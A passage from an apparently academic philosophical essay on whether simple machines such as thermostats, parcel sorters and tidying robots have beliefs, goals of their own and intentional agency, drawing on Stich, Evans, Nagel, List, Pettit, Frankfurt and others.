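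If a living room is at 17 °C and the thermostat dial is at 20, the heating comes on. If somebody turns the dial to 15, the heating goes off, although the room temperature and the reading haven't changed. The same reading can therefore lead to different actions when the goal changes, which is the sort of thing we use beliefs and desires to explain. The state "too cold" is still inseparable from the command to turn on the heating, but "17 °C" is arguably a separate description of the room.

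Millikan might not count a thermostat's temperature reading as a belief. She discusses evidence that bees have an inner map on which they mark the position of nectar. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, she counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes a situation and directs a response to it. Similarly, the thermostat only ever uses its reading to control the heating. The case for calling the reading a belief would be stronger if it also helped to control the blinds, or if the thermostat stored it and used it the next morning to set when the heating starts.

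The fixed-rule sorter is more like the frost guard. Changing the 5 kg in its rule would only change which parcels the command applies to. The trained sorter's output also amounts to "one for lane B, so push". By contrast, a tidying robot that records where a bottle is can use that record to fetch the bottle, or to avoid knocking it over on the way to a sock. The record doesn't determine which of these the robot does.

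To show that the robot's record of the bottle is a separate description, we would have to see the robot use it for different goals. Flexible behaviour alone doesn't show this. Danón, in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, distinguishes "pure" pushmi-pullyu representations from more complex ones that allow more flexible responses. A robot could therefore vary its route to a bottle in many ways while its record of the bottle still functioned partly as a command to fetch it.

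Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* raises a more general problem for Millikan's theory, which is a form of teleosemantics and so explains what a state represents by its biological function. Artiga argues that if such a theory treats simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, it has to treat all representations that way, including human beliefs. If so, Millikan can't use this feature to distinguish beliefs from simpler states. We could still distinguish a state that serves one goal from a state that can serve many, since we can find out how many goals a state can serve without a theory of what it represents.

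If we drop the requirement that a belief be separable from a command, we can say that the frost guard has a belief. But it is then hard to say what its desire is, because its one state would have to be both. This affects the conflict between the four claims, because an intentional agent in List's sense acts on beliefs and desires, and it is doubtful that the frost guard has either as a distinct state. We can therefore say that it represents the cold but deny that it is an intentional agent, which is harder to do for a thermostat with a dial.

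### Use in inference

The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same face, with the pupils enlarged in one. The men regularly found the face with the larger pupils more attractive, but they couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference between the photographs. Presumably some state in each man's mind registered the size of the pupils. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such states *subdoxastic* because they help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

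Stich thinks beliefs differ from these states in two ways. We normally have conscious access to our beliefs, and we can use them in many kinds of inference. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, together with suitable others, can lead to almost any other. If a man believes that the pupils in one photograph are larger, and also that the earlobes are, he may conclude that several features of the face are larger. He probably won't draw this conclusion if his visual system has registered the pupils but he has formed no belief about them.

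Stich also uses an example from linguistics. Suppose English speakers have a certain grammatical rule stored in their minds without being aware of it. One of them believes that if this is a rule of English, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude from the stored rule and this belief that Chomsky is mistaken. If she were a linguist who believed that English had the rule, she probably would.

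The philosopher Gilbert Harman, by contrast, held that we infer how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlapping surfaces, and that this inference starts from the stimulation of the retina. Because we use these stimulations in inference as we use beliefs, he saw some reason to say that we believe them. Stich agrees that perception may involve this kind of inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. Stich's position seems more sensible for machines too. We might say the sorter makes an inference when it compares 6 with 5 and moves its arm, but the reading can't contribute to any other conclusion.

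Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains a similar distinction that Gareth Evans argued for. A rat that has fallen ill after eating a certain food will avoid it, and we might say it believes the food is poisonous. But a person who believes this can also keep the food away from her family, take tiny doses every day to build up resistance, or eat just enough to get out of an unwelcome obligation. Her belief is "at the service of" indefinitely many projects, while the rat's state serves only one. Wright says we might begin to think the rat does have a belief if it moved the poison to a rival's feeding place, kept its young from eating any, and put some in the experimenter's tea.

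The fixed-rule sorter is like the rat, because its weight reading serves only one purpose. Another machine might use a parcel's weight to choose a lane, slow the belt and calculate how much more a van can carry, and might flag a label that says a heavy parcel contains feathers. It would be much more natural to say that this machine believes the parcel is heavy, even if it weighed parcels no more accurately than the sorter, because it could use the result in more ways.

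Evans also proposed the *generality constraint*. According to Clapp and Duhau's *Varieties of the generality constraint*, he held that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. They must also be able to think that b is F, that c is F, and so on. For example, if I can think that the parcel is heavy and the van is wet, I can also think that the parcel is wet and the van is heavy.

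If the sorter can represent only that something heavy is on the scale, it trivially satisfies the constraint as literally stated, because it has no other ideas to combine with this one. But Evans's underlying idea is that a thought has parts we can reuse in other thoughts. Nothing about the sorter gives us reason to divide its state into one part that stands for the parcel and another that stands for being heavy.

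The constraint can also be too demanding. Evans exempted nonsensical combinations, and Clapp and Duhau give "Caesar is prime" as an example of one he would have excluded. He also conceded that even human thought may only come close to meeting the constraint. Clapp and Duhau argue that we have to specify what kind of ability the constraint requires, what it is to entertain a thought, and how many of the possible combinations somebody must be able to think. If all three standards are strict, it is implausible that thinkers have to meet the constraint, and if all three are lax, the constraint excludes hardly anything.

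Carruthers (2012) argues in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the view that invertebrates have concepts. A tidying robot could probably meet some of the weaker versions too. If it keeps separate records of objects and places, it can represent a bottle behind the chair, a sock behind the chair and a bottle under the table, even if it has never found a bottle there. The trained sorter is more like Hess's subjects. It may contain a pattern of activity that occurs with large parcels, but that pattern can only affect which lane it sends them to.

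We shouldn't ask more of machines than we do of people. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states we express in words don't fully meet such standards. People often fail to notice that two of their beliefs conflict, or to draw an obvious conclusion. So it would be unreasonable to deny that the robot has beliefs just because it can't use its records in every possible inference.

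But if we drop the requirement altogether, we count far too many states as beliefs. Our visual system judges depth by comparing the positions of tiny details on our two retinas, and we would have to say that we believe all the results. Stich suggests a more modest description, on which a state represents something if it resembles the corresponding belief in its causes or effects, and he sets no minimum for how close the resemblance must be. We can therefore say that the sorter's reading represents the parcel's weight without concluding that the sorter believes anything.

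This requirement makes it harder to hold the first claim together with the third. Evans denies that the rat has a belief because, in his view, beliefs work together with a variety of other beliefs, desires and intentions. A machine whose states meet this standard also has desires and acts on them, so it is an intentional agent by List's definition. Machines like the sorter clearly aren't intentional agents, so by Evans's standard they don't have beliefs.

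### The stuck sensor

Suppose a thermostat turns on the heater below 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and its thermometer gets stuck at 67. The heater will keep running. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, uses this example to explain that a thermostat doesn't predict that heating the room will raise the reading, so it isn't surprised when the reading stays the same. Even if the room becomes unbearably hot, the thermostat will be in the same state as on a freezing night.

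The supplement then compares thermostats with digger wasps. A wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in.

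Being wrong is different from registering that one is wrong. Bennett argues that something can have beliefs only if it can be mistaken or ignorant, because otherwise we would learn no more from "it believes that the room is cold" than from "the room is cold". The thermostat with the stuck sensor can be wrong in this sense, at least by the standards of the people who use it, but it can't register its error.

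Fabre's wasps suggest that we shouldn't require every believer to learn from failure. One wasp went through the routine forty times without changing her plan, but she found the cricket each time and dragged it back. Her failure to learn is no reason to deny that she had a belief about where the cricket was.

A very limited ability to register errors is also easy to build into a machine. Suppose we add a timer to the thermostat, so that a red light comes on if the heater has run for three hours and the reading hasn't changed. The thermostat now responds to a stuck sensor, but it responds the same way to a broken boiler, and its reading is still 67. To correct the reading, it would need a second source of information, such as a thermometer in the hall, and a way to work out which source is more reliable. It would then be combining several pieces of information to reach a conclusion. So the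 ability to register errors seems useful mainly as evidence that a system can make inferences.

The fixed-rule sorter can't detect that its scale reads 2 kg too high. The trained sorter can't detect its errors either, now that its training is over, so if a new kind of packaging misleads it once, the same packaging will mislead it again. By contrast, the tidying robot that reached for a reflection could use its failure to correct its record of where the bottle was.

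If a believer doesn't have to detect its own errors, we can say that the thermostat has a false belief about the room. Only an observer can tell that it is false, because the thermostat's state would be the same if the belief were true. This doesn't seem a serious problem, since people also have false beliefs they never discover.

### Consciousness

None of these requirements mentions experience. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, divides dispositional theories of belief into two groups. On *narrow* theories, belief depends only on how somebody is disposed to behave and think, while on *wide* theories it also depends on what conscious experiences they are disposed to have.

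Stalnaker's narrow theory defines belief and desire together. You believe something if you tend to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. You desire something if you tend to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. On this theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards can count as a believer. The same reasoning seems to apply to a thermostat, which acts in a way that would bring the room to 20 °C if the room were cold. It is harder to apply to the fixed-rule sorter, because we would first have to identify something the sorter desires.

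Other theories that don't mention consciousness are more demanding. Fodor thinks beliefs must have contents that can be true or false, and desires must have contents that can be satisfied or unsatisfied. He also thinks both must have effects, and that everyday generalisations about them must be largely true. The thermostat's reading arguably has a content and certainly has effects, but few of those generalisations apply to it. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles that science finds for them in human psychology, might deny that any of the four machines has beliefs.

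Wide theories give stricter results. Schwitzgebel's theory, the main example, makes a machine without experiences at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that, to their knowledge, he hasn't argued that a theory that includes experiences explains more than one that includes only behaviour and thought. They also argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. This is a good reason to think that we can ascribe beliefs to something without first settling whether it is conscious. But it doesn't prove that there can be beliefs without consciousness, since we can often know that one thing is present without knowing about another that it depends on.

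The best argument for the requirement comes from cases in which a state has one of Stich's two marks of belief but not the other. A later paper, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case in which you are conscious of a grammatical rule and ready to judge that it is correct, but don't use it to infer anything about Chomsky. It seems natural to say that you believe the rule but fail to draw its consequences. If so, conscious access may matter more than inference. This would also help explain why we criticise people for unreasonable beliefs but not for the measurements their visual systems make.

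Conscious access has to mean more than being able to report a state. A screen that displayed "heavy" whenever the sorter's reading was above 5 kg would hardly give the sorter a belief. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* asks whether there could be a "cognitive zombie", a creature that can think but has no capacity for consciousness. If none of the four machines is conscious, anyone who thinks such a creature is impossible should deny that any of them has beliefs.

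If we drop the requirement, we need another explanation of why beliefs, unlike other states, are open to rational criticism. If we keep it, we get the same answer for all four machines, and we still have to explain why it is so much more natural to talk about the beliefs of a robot that drives round a chair to reach a bottle than about those of a scale connected to an arm.

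## Whether a goal set by someone else can be the machine's own

A machine with beliefs is an intentional agent in List's sense only if it also has something like a desire. People who doubt that machines are agents often say that a machine's goal belongs to whoever built or uses it. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "goal", which has at least three meanings.

### Functions, set points and objectives

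The fixed-rule sorter's function is to put heavy parcels in lane B, and people might loosely call this its goal. A thermostat also has a function, such as keeping a family comfortable, but it has a set point as well. A tidying robot represents an objective, such as "the bottle is upright". An objective need not concern anything the machine is currently measuring, so the robot can look for a bottle it hasn't seen yet.

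A system's goal can differ from the function of its behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which biologists can check with artificial lights, but that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but agrees that function and goal can differ. Similarly, a thermostat will keep an empty room at 20 °C if the family goes on holiday and forgets to turn it down.

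The fixed-rule sorter has only a function, since it has no goal state and never checks its results. Ernest Nagel thought the knee reflex was programmed but not goal-directed, and the sorter's arm is similar. The same is true of the trained sorter, since it gets no feedback once it is in use.

### Purpose as feedback

The best-known attempt to explain purpose without mentioning minds is Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed to classify an object's behaviour from the outside, by its inputs and outputs. For them, behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

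"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that only some machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock has a use and moves in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. Somebody may use a gun to hit a target, but could just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because signals from the target keep correcting its course. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, meaning that the size of the remaining error controls what the machine does next.

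Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the same explanation covered people. When we decide to drink from a glass of water, we choose the purpose, not the individual muscle movements. They also noticed that feedback goes wrong in similar ways in people and machines. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard and overshoot further, until it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, may look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely and the water spills.

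The account is less clear about a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim. The three authors call the strike purposeful, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they require a signal from the goal to start any purposeful movement, but require it to guide the movement throughout only in the cases they call "teleological". On this looser standard, one might argue that the sorter's push is purposeful too, since the parcel starts it. However, the scale's signal carries no information about lane B, whereas the snake aims at where the frog was a moment ago.

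### A room that cools by 2 degrees

Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 °C. Its error is

error = set point − reading

Like McCarthy's thermostat, it switches the heating on when the error reaches 1, off when it reaches −1, and otherwise leaves it alone.

On a cold day somebody opens a window. The heating comes on at 19 °C, but heat escapes faster than the boiler can replace it, and the room cools to 18 °C. The error is now 20 − 18 = 2. Then somebody closes the window. With the window properly shut, the heating warms the room by 1 degree every 20 minutes, and the room loses 1 degree an hour once the heating is off. If the window is still slightly ajar, the room warms only half as fast:

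| Minutes | Window shut | Error | Heating | Window ajar | Error | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 °C | 2 | on | 18 °C | 2 | on |
| 40 | 20 °C | 0 | on | 19 °C | 1 | on |
| 60 | 21 °C | −1 | off | 19.5 °C | 0.5 | on |
| 120 | 20 °C | 0 | off | 21 °C | −1 | off |

The thermostat has no information about the window. It runs the heating for an extra hour when the window is open because the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature closes more slowly. A timer that always ran the heating for 60 minutes would do just as well with the window shut, but it would leave the draughty room at 19.5 °C.

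In such cases people look for two things, which Nagel named *plasticity* and *persistence*. As Okasha explains them, a system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise throw it off course. The thermostat is persistent, as the draughty window shows. Its plasticity is limited, because it can start from 18 °C or 12 °C but has only one way to warm the room. The tidying robot has several ways to reach a bottle, so it shows both properties to a higher degree.

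A marble in a bowl seems to pass as well. It ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, and returns there if we push it. Nagel added a further requirement, which Okasha calls somewhat obscure, to exclude such cases. The idea seems to be that a simple physical law explains everything the marble does. In a heating system, the reading and the heat come from separate parts that we can disconnect by cutting a wire, whereas we can't disconnect the marble's position from the force that pulls it down.

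### Stopped clocks and the Holy Grail

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the feedback account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Some of his counterexamples, which Nahas describes, concern things that reach a final condition by accident. A roulette wheel with an added weight tends to stop in the same place, so it seems to have acquired a purpose. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve also reaches a final condition that coincides with an event.

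In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's objections by adding a class of passive purposeful behaviour, which includes the movements of the weighted wheel and a compass needle. They held that a purpose should be recognisable from the act itself, without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts. Adding the passive class seems an unnecessary concession, because neither the wheel nor the clock measures an error and corrects it. Taylor's examples therefore count against the broad definition of a goal as a final condition, but not against the narrower idea of behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

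His other examples are more damaging. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, but if there is no Grail, it can't have sent them any signals. Even a torpedo's goal is arguably the ship's destruction, which hasn't happened yet, rather than the ship itself. So a goal can't always be an object in the system's surroundings. Sometimes it has to be something inside the system, such as a representation of the Grail.

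We can answer this objection for both the thermostat and the tidying robot. When the room is at 18 °C, the thermostat responds to its set point of 20 °C, which exists even though the room is not at that temperature. The robot can search for a sock that somebody has already put in the wash, because it represents the sock as being in the drawer. Okasha raises a more general doubt about whether goals are objective features of living things or are projected onto them by people. This doubt is less worrying for a thermostat, since we can read its set point off the dial.

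### Serving a purpose

But the dial also shows why people hesitate to say that the goal is the thermostat's own. If somebody turns the dial from 20 °C to 15 °C, the thermostat will hold the room at 15 °C just as steadily, and it has no stake in either temperature.

Philosophers often express this by distinguishing *extrinsic* from *intrinsic* purpose. A knife gets its extrinsic purpose from its maker or user. An organism seems to have intrinsic purposes, since its activity is directed towards its own growth, survival and reproduction. (Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they meant only that the steering is part of how it works.) Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, accepts that guided missiles and thermostats pursue goals, with the persistence and plasticity that this requires. But he reserves the term "agent" for systems that determine their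 own goals, and he denies that missiles and thermostats qualify because their design determines their goals from outside.

The philosopher Hans Jonas accused the feedback theorists of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas explains his argument with the example of a pilot. A pilot who keeps a plane level corrects errors, as an autopilot would, but he does so for a further reason, such as getting home. We can ignore his reasons only if he is just following orders. Then he is acting like a robot, and we still have to explain the purpose of the commander who gave the orders. Jonas concluded that such a series of purposes has to end with a being that has ultimate concerns of its own. He thought that every living thing has at least one such concern, because it has to keep working to stay in existence.

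Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, define an agent as an individual that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms that come from its need to sustain itself. A bacterium, for example, should move towards food because it will otherwise cease to exist. This is true whether or not the bacterium represents it or anybody wants the bacterium to survive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces such self-maintenance from the simplest precursors of cells up to human autonomy. The definition doesn't exclude machines, because it requires a certain kind of organisation rather than life.

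None of the four machines has this organisation, which Fulda describes as a network of parts that together produce and maintain one another, as in a cell's metabolism. A warm room does nothing to maintain the thermostat, which would last just as long in a drawer. A tidying robot that drives to its charger when its battery is low seems a little closer to looking after itself, but it needs the charge only to keep running. If we left it uncharged in a cupboard, it would still exist next year, whereas the body of an animal that stops eating soon starts to break down.

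This account explains well why success matters to a bacterium and why nothing seems to matter to a thermostat. It is less convincing as a test of which goals are something's own. A Pacific salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, spawns and dies. A mother may run into a burning house to save her child. Spawning and saving the child seem to be their own goals, even though pursuing them may be fatal. Nahas's view that agents pursue a whole way of life, made up of many activities across the life cycle, fits the salmon better. But if reproduction can be an organism's own goal even when it kills the organism, self-maintenance can't be what makes every goal its own.

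### Where people get their goals

If a goal set from outside can never be one's own, many human goals aren't our own either. We didn't choose to want food or company, and our parents and teachers gave us many of our other aims. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that if natural selection has shaped an animal's goal-directed behaviour, the animal causes that behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower causes its own. Anyone who denies that the lawnmower has its own goals because a designer set them therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to an animal shaped by natural selection. Dennett makes a similar comparison about meaning, using his example of a robot that guards a sleeper.

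Employees are an even more familiar example. Suppose the sorter breaks down and the manager asks a woman to put parcels over 5 kg in lane B by hand. The goal comes from the manager, but she is plainly acting on it, and she puts each parcel in its lane on purpose.

This shows that a goal can come from somebody else and still be one that we act on, but not that the thermostat is like the employee. She accepts the manager's goal because it serves other goals of hers, such as earning a living, and she could refuse. The thermostat has no other goals that maintaining 20 °C could serve. A baby's hunger may be a better comparison. The baby didn't choose to want milk, doesn't want it for the sake of anything else and can't question whether it should, yet the hunger is surely the baby's own. Jonas could reply that the hunger helps keep the baby alive, and others would say that what matters is that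 the baby feels it, but neither reply depends on where the hunger came from.

Recent work on AI agents also gives little weight to where goals come from. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) argue in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that the fact that developers assign an agent's goals doesn't by itself determine whether those goals have become the agent's own commitments. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation for it to act on their behalf. An agent can therefore be autonomous even if its goals originally came from outside. Ferreira treats ownership separately, so one company could run an agent while a customer holds its mandate. Ferreira's distinctions concern whom an agent answers to and leave open whether it cares about what it is doing.

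Ferreira doesn't think feedback is enough for agency. Feedback explains how a system keeps to a target once it is active, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter more than the others. A thermostat never has to choose between targets in this way, but a personal assistant may. For example, it may receive a critical warning from its user's workplace together with a series of messages about a school event. Normally it should deal with the warning first, but if the messages say that the user's child is on the way to hospital, it should deal with them first.

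*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* also locates agency in the weighing of several goals. It holds that an organism acts for itself where natural selection hasn't fixed in advance what it should do, so the organism has to decide. This would distinguish some animals from lawnmowers. It is harder to apply to a tidying robot that has only enough charge left to fetch one object, a bottle or a sock. If engineers gave each object a fixed number of points, they have in effect already made the choice. If the robot picks one at random, the choice hardly seems more its own. The robot seems to lack a way to consider which of the two is worth fetching.

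### Endorsing and revising a goal

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* explains ownership by distinguishing ordinary desires from desires about desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wants this desire not to determine what he does. When he gives in, the desire moves him against his will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. On a natural reading, a desire is fully a person's own if they endorse it, wherever it came from.

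Frankfurt used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. He included young children and all nonhuman animals. The thermostat and the tidying robot could at most be wantons. But a dog that runs to its bowl is acting on its desire for food, even if it never considers whether it should have that desire. If we want to say that the dog acts, we can't require a creature to endorse a goal in order to have it.

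In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard connects agency with unity. On her view, an action is a person's own when it comes from the person as a whole and not from some force at work in them, and people achieve this unity by governing themselves by principles. Whether a goal belongs to a machine would then depend on whether something in the machine unifies its goals, which a thermostat never has to do because it has only one.

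Engineers can easily build a machine that revises its goals in some sense. A thermostat could lower its set point to 12 °C when nobody has been at home for two days, changing one goal to serve another, such as saving fuel. But it couldn't assess whether saving fuel was worthwhile. The engineers could add a rule for that, but then it couldn't assess the new rule. Frankfurt faces a similar problem. If I got my desires from my upbringing, I may have got my desires about them in the same way, and it isn't obvious why the second kind should count as more my own. Korsgaard's idea of unity avoids this problem better, because adding another level isn't enough to produce unity.

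Yoshizawa and Kanai propose tests for AI agents that don't depend on what the agents say about themselves. After an agent has formed a commitment in earlier interactions, researchers give it new choices. Nobody tells it to honour the commitment, and doing so sometimes sets back its other objectives. If the commitment matters, removing it should change what the agent chooses. Researchers can also check whether the agent revises the commitment when someone gives it a relevant reason. Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many current language-model agents with memory to pass the basic versions of these tests.

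A goal set by someone else might count as a machine's own if the machine keeps pursuing it without further instructions and gives up other objectives for it. A thermostat meets the first condition too easily, since it will keep to 20 °C for years, and it can't meet the second because it has no other objective. A tidying robot might do better. If somebody told it yesterday to look after the bottles, it might drive past a nearby sock today to pick up a bottle, and leave the sock on the floor when its battery runs low. A more revealing test is whether either machine can respond to reasons. If fuel becomes too expensive, we can explain this to an employee who looks after the boiler, and she may suggest a lower temperature herself, whereas we can only change the thermostat's goal by turning the dial.

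An employee can make a goal her own in a way that a simple machine can't. But this is a difference in what she can do about a goal, and it doesn't show that having a goal requires her abilities.

### Is design a kind of manipulation?

According to another argument, a machine's goals are not its own, whatever abilities it has. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann is a devoted philosopher because of values she developed over her life. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until the dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Ann and Beth now want the same things and reason about them in the same way. But Beth doesn't seem autonomous in living by her new values, because she acquired them through a process that bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

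Mäkelä and Hakli (2016) apply Mele's account to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required of a moral agent would lack autonomy, and therefore responsibility, because of its history as an engineered product. They restate the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares designing a machine to manipulating a person. Suppose X secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that harm Z. Y may still be responsible, because she may really want to harm Z. But if X implants that desire and makes Y unable to conceive of doing anything else, Y isn't responsible, even though she does exactly what she wants. Courtenage thinks that design similarly determines what a machine believes and wants, so that it will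 achieve its designers' goal without being aware of this. The machine is therefore excused too, if manipulation excuses Y.

Courtenage answers several objections:

- **A machine may choose partly at random.** He replies that the designers also decided that it would use chance and act on the result.
- **It may be able to rewrite its own program.** It would still have to judge the changes by standards that came from its original design.
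- **Companies are also designed, and we hold them responsible.** They have human members, whose free will isn't part of the company's design, and a machine has no such members.

His answer about rewriting seems to apply to people too. A woman who reconsiders her upbringing also starts from standards that she owes partly to that upbringing. If starting from such standards makes free choice impossible for machines, it is hard to see how a company could get free choice from its human members.

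Courtenage takes one objection more seriously. Suppose somebody builds a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and leaves it to learn how. Its design settles much less about what it will do. He cites the philosopher Michael Garnett's argument that people can be free enough to be responsible as long as others don't influence them too strongly, and allows that a weakly designed machine might pass a similar threshold. This concession means that whether a machine is excused depends on how much its designer settled in advance, and not merely on whether it had a designer.

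Beth also differs from a new robot in that she already had values and the ability to reflect on them, and the brainwashers bypassed both. A new robot has no earlier values for its engineers to override. It is more like another of Mele's examples, in which a goddess creates a human embryo so that the man who grows from it will perform a particular action thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether he is any less responsible for that action than other people are for theirs, so the claim that being designed excuses an agent is far more controversial than the claim that being brainwashed does.

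The argument is hardly needed for the four simple machines, because nobody would blame a thermostat for a cold room even if no one had designed it. It is also about responsibility rather than agency itself. Courtenage himself describes designed machines as intentional agents whose choices other people have settled in advance. After the brainwashing, Beth still writes philosophy papers on purpose. If she can act intentionally on implanted values, then the fact that a thermostat's owner chose 20 °C is not enough to show that the thermostat isn't an intentional agent.

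## What separates goal-directed behaviour from intentional agency

Philosophers who accept that a thermostat has a goal disagree about whether it acts on purpose. Some think acting on purpose takes very little more than having a goal, because a system that reliably pursues a goal using what it registers about its surroundings is already an agent. Others think it takes something that simple machines lack, such as understanding what one is doing or being able to plan. Computer scientists have also proposed tests for intentional agency that engineers could run on a machine, or at least imagine running.

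### Two robots and a sunflower

A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it would be implausible to call it an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, uses this example to show that pursuing a goal isn't enough for agency. The sunflower has to cope only with changes in the sun's angle, whereas an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through more significant changes and adjust its actions to suit them. An agent needs only one goal. Our tidying robot is modelled on one that Pettit and List imagined, which only stands fallen objects upright. Pettit counts that robot as an agent because it can do this in so many different situations.

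Pettit, drawing on the tradition of David Hume, describes an agent as something that reliably forms beliefs and reliably acts on them to fulfil its desires. An agent can fail at either. Odd lighting may mislead a robot about where a cup is, or the robot may locate the cup correctly and then knock it off the table. These failures don't disqualify the robot as an agent, because an agent has to be reliable only in normal circumstances.

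A second robot with the same camera, wheels and gripper might clear the table by dropping everything into a bin. When both robots register that a bottle is lying near the edge, the first stands it up and the second throws it away. We couldn't tell which robot would do what from what they had registered alone, or where either would drive next from their goals alone. If we know both, we can predict roughly what each robot will do on new tables.

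This robustness matters to Pettit. Strangers on a beach may form a human chain to rescue a child from the sea. They act together, but there may be no fact about what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, because nothing organises the group beyond this one rescue. So the group isn't an agent, although each of its members is.

A thermostat responds to every temperature, but temperature is the only thing it has to deal with, which makes it more like the sunflower than the robots. Pettit leaves it to intuition how much variation is enough, so someone could reasonably say that the thermostat just qualifies as an intentional agent.

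### When do we need to call something an agent?

List defines an intentional agent in much the same way, but his main interest is in free will, for which he sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

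A state is a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. For example, List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote "yes". Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if some detail of the situation had been different.

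Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C registers that the room is at 17 °C and turns on the heating. If it had registered 20 °C, the heating would have stayed off. If it had registered 17 °C on a rainy day, or after somebody had moved the sofa, the heating would still have come on. Both kinds of counterfactual are also true of the set point, since a thermostat set to 15 °C would have left the heating off. They are true even of the fixed-rule sorter, because its arm moves when the scale reads more than 5 kg and otherwise stays still. So the counterfactuals only show whether a state that we already count as a belief or a desire controls what happens, not whether it is one.

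List also describes causal control in terms of *control variables*, which are quantities we can change to produce systematic changes in an outcome. He follows the philosopher John Campbell in holding that the control variables for human actions are psychological. We can get people to vote differently by giving them information, but the exact state of their neurons is too fine-grained to serve as a control variable. In a simple thermostat, the bend of a metal strip controls the heating just as well as any belief does. This distinguishes the thermostat from a voter, although the comparison is less clear for thermostats in general, since some contain no metal strip.

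It is harder to say whether a thermostat has alternative possibilities. In List's view, a full physical description of a system may allow only one outcome, while a coarser description of it as an agent leaves several open. He dislikes alcohol and predictably orders a soft drink in restaurants, yet he says that the choice is up to him. Even a coarse description of a thermostat settles the outcome, because the reading, the set point and whether the heating is already on determine what it will do. But if the coarse description of List includes his dislike of alcohol, his order seems nearly as settled, so it is doubtful that this condition alone can exclude the thermostat.

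He excludes the thermostat because we have no need to explain it as an agent. He says the same of a chess computer that picks whichever move scores highest on some objective function, since we could instead describe it as following a rule that takes it from each board position to the next. Because such explanations are feasible for both devices, and by some standards simpler, he thinks it would be an over-interpretation to credit either with free will. In a footnote, he considers the objection that if we can state the chess computer's rule only by mentioning the objective function, we may not have eliminated choice from the description. This objection is weaker for a thermostat, because "on at one degree below the number on the dial" is a complete rule whether or not we call that number a goal.

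This argument supports less than it seems to, because List treats the need to describe a system as an agent as evidence that it is one, not as the definition of agency. A thermostat could therefore be an agent by his definition even though nobody needs to describe it as one. To rule this out, he would have to say that its temperature reading and set point aren't really representations, or that they don't guide its behaviour in the right way.

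### McCarthy on deliberate action

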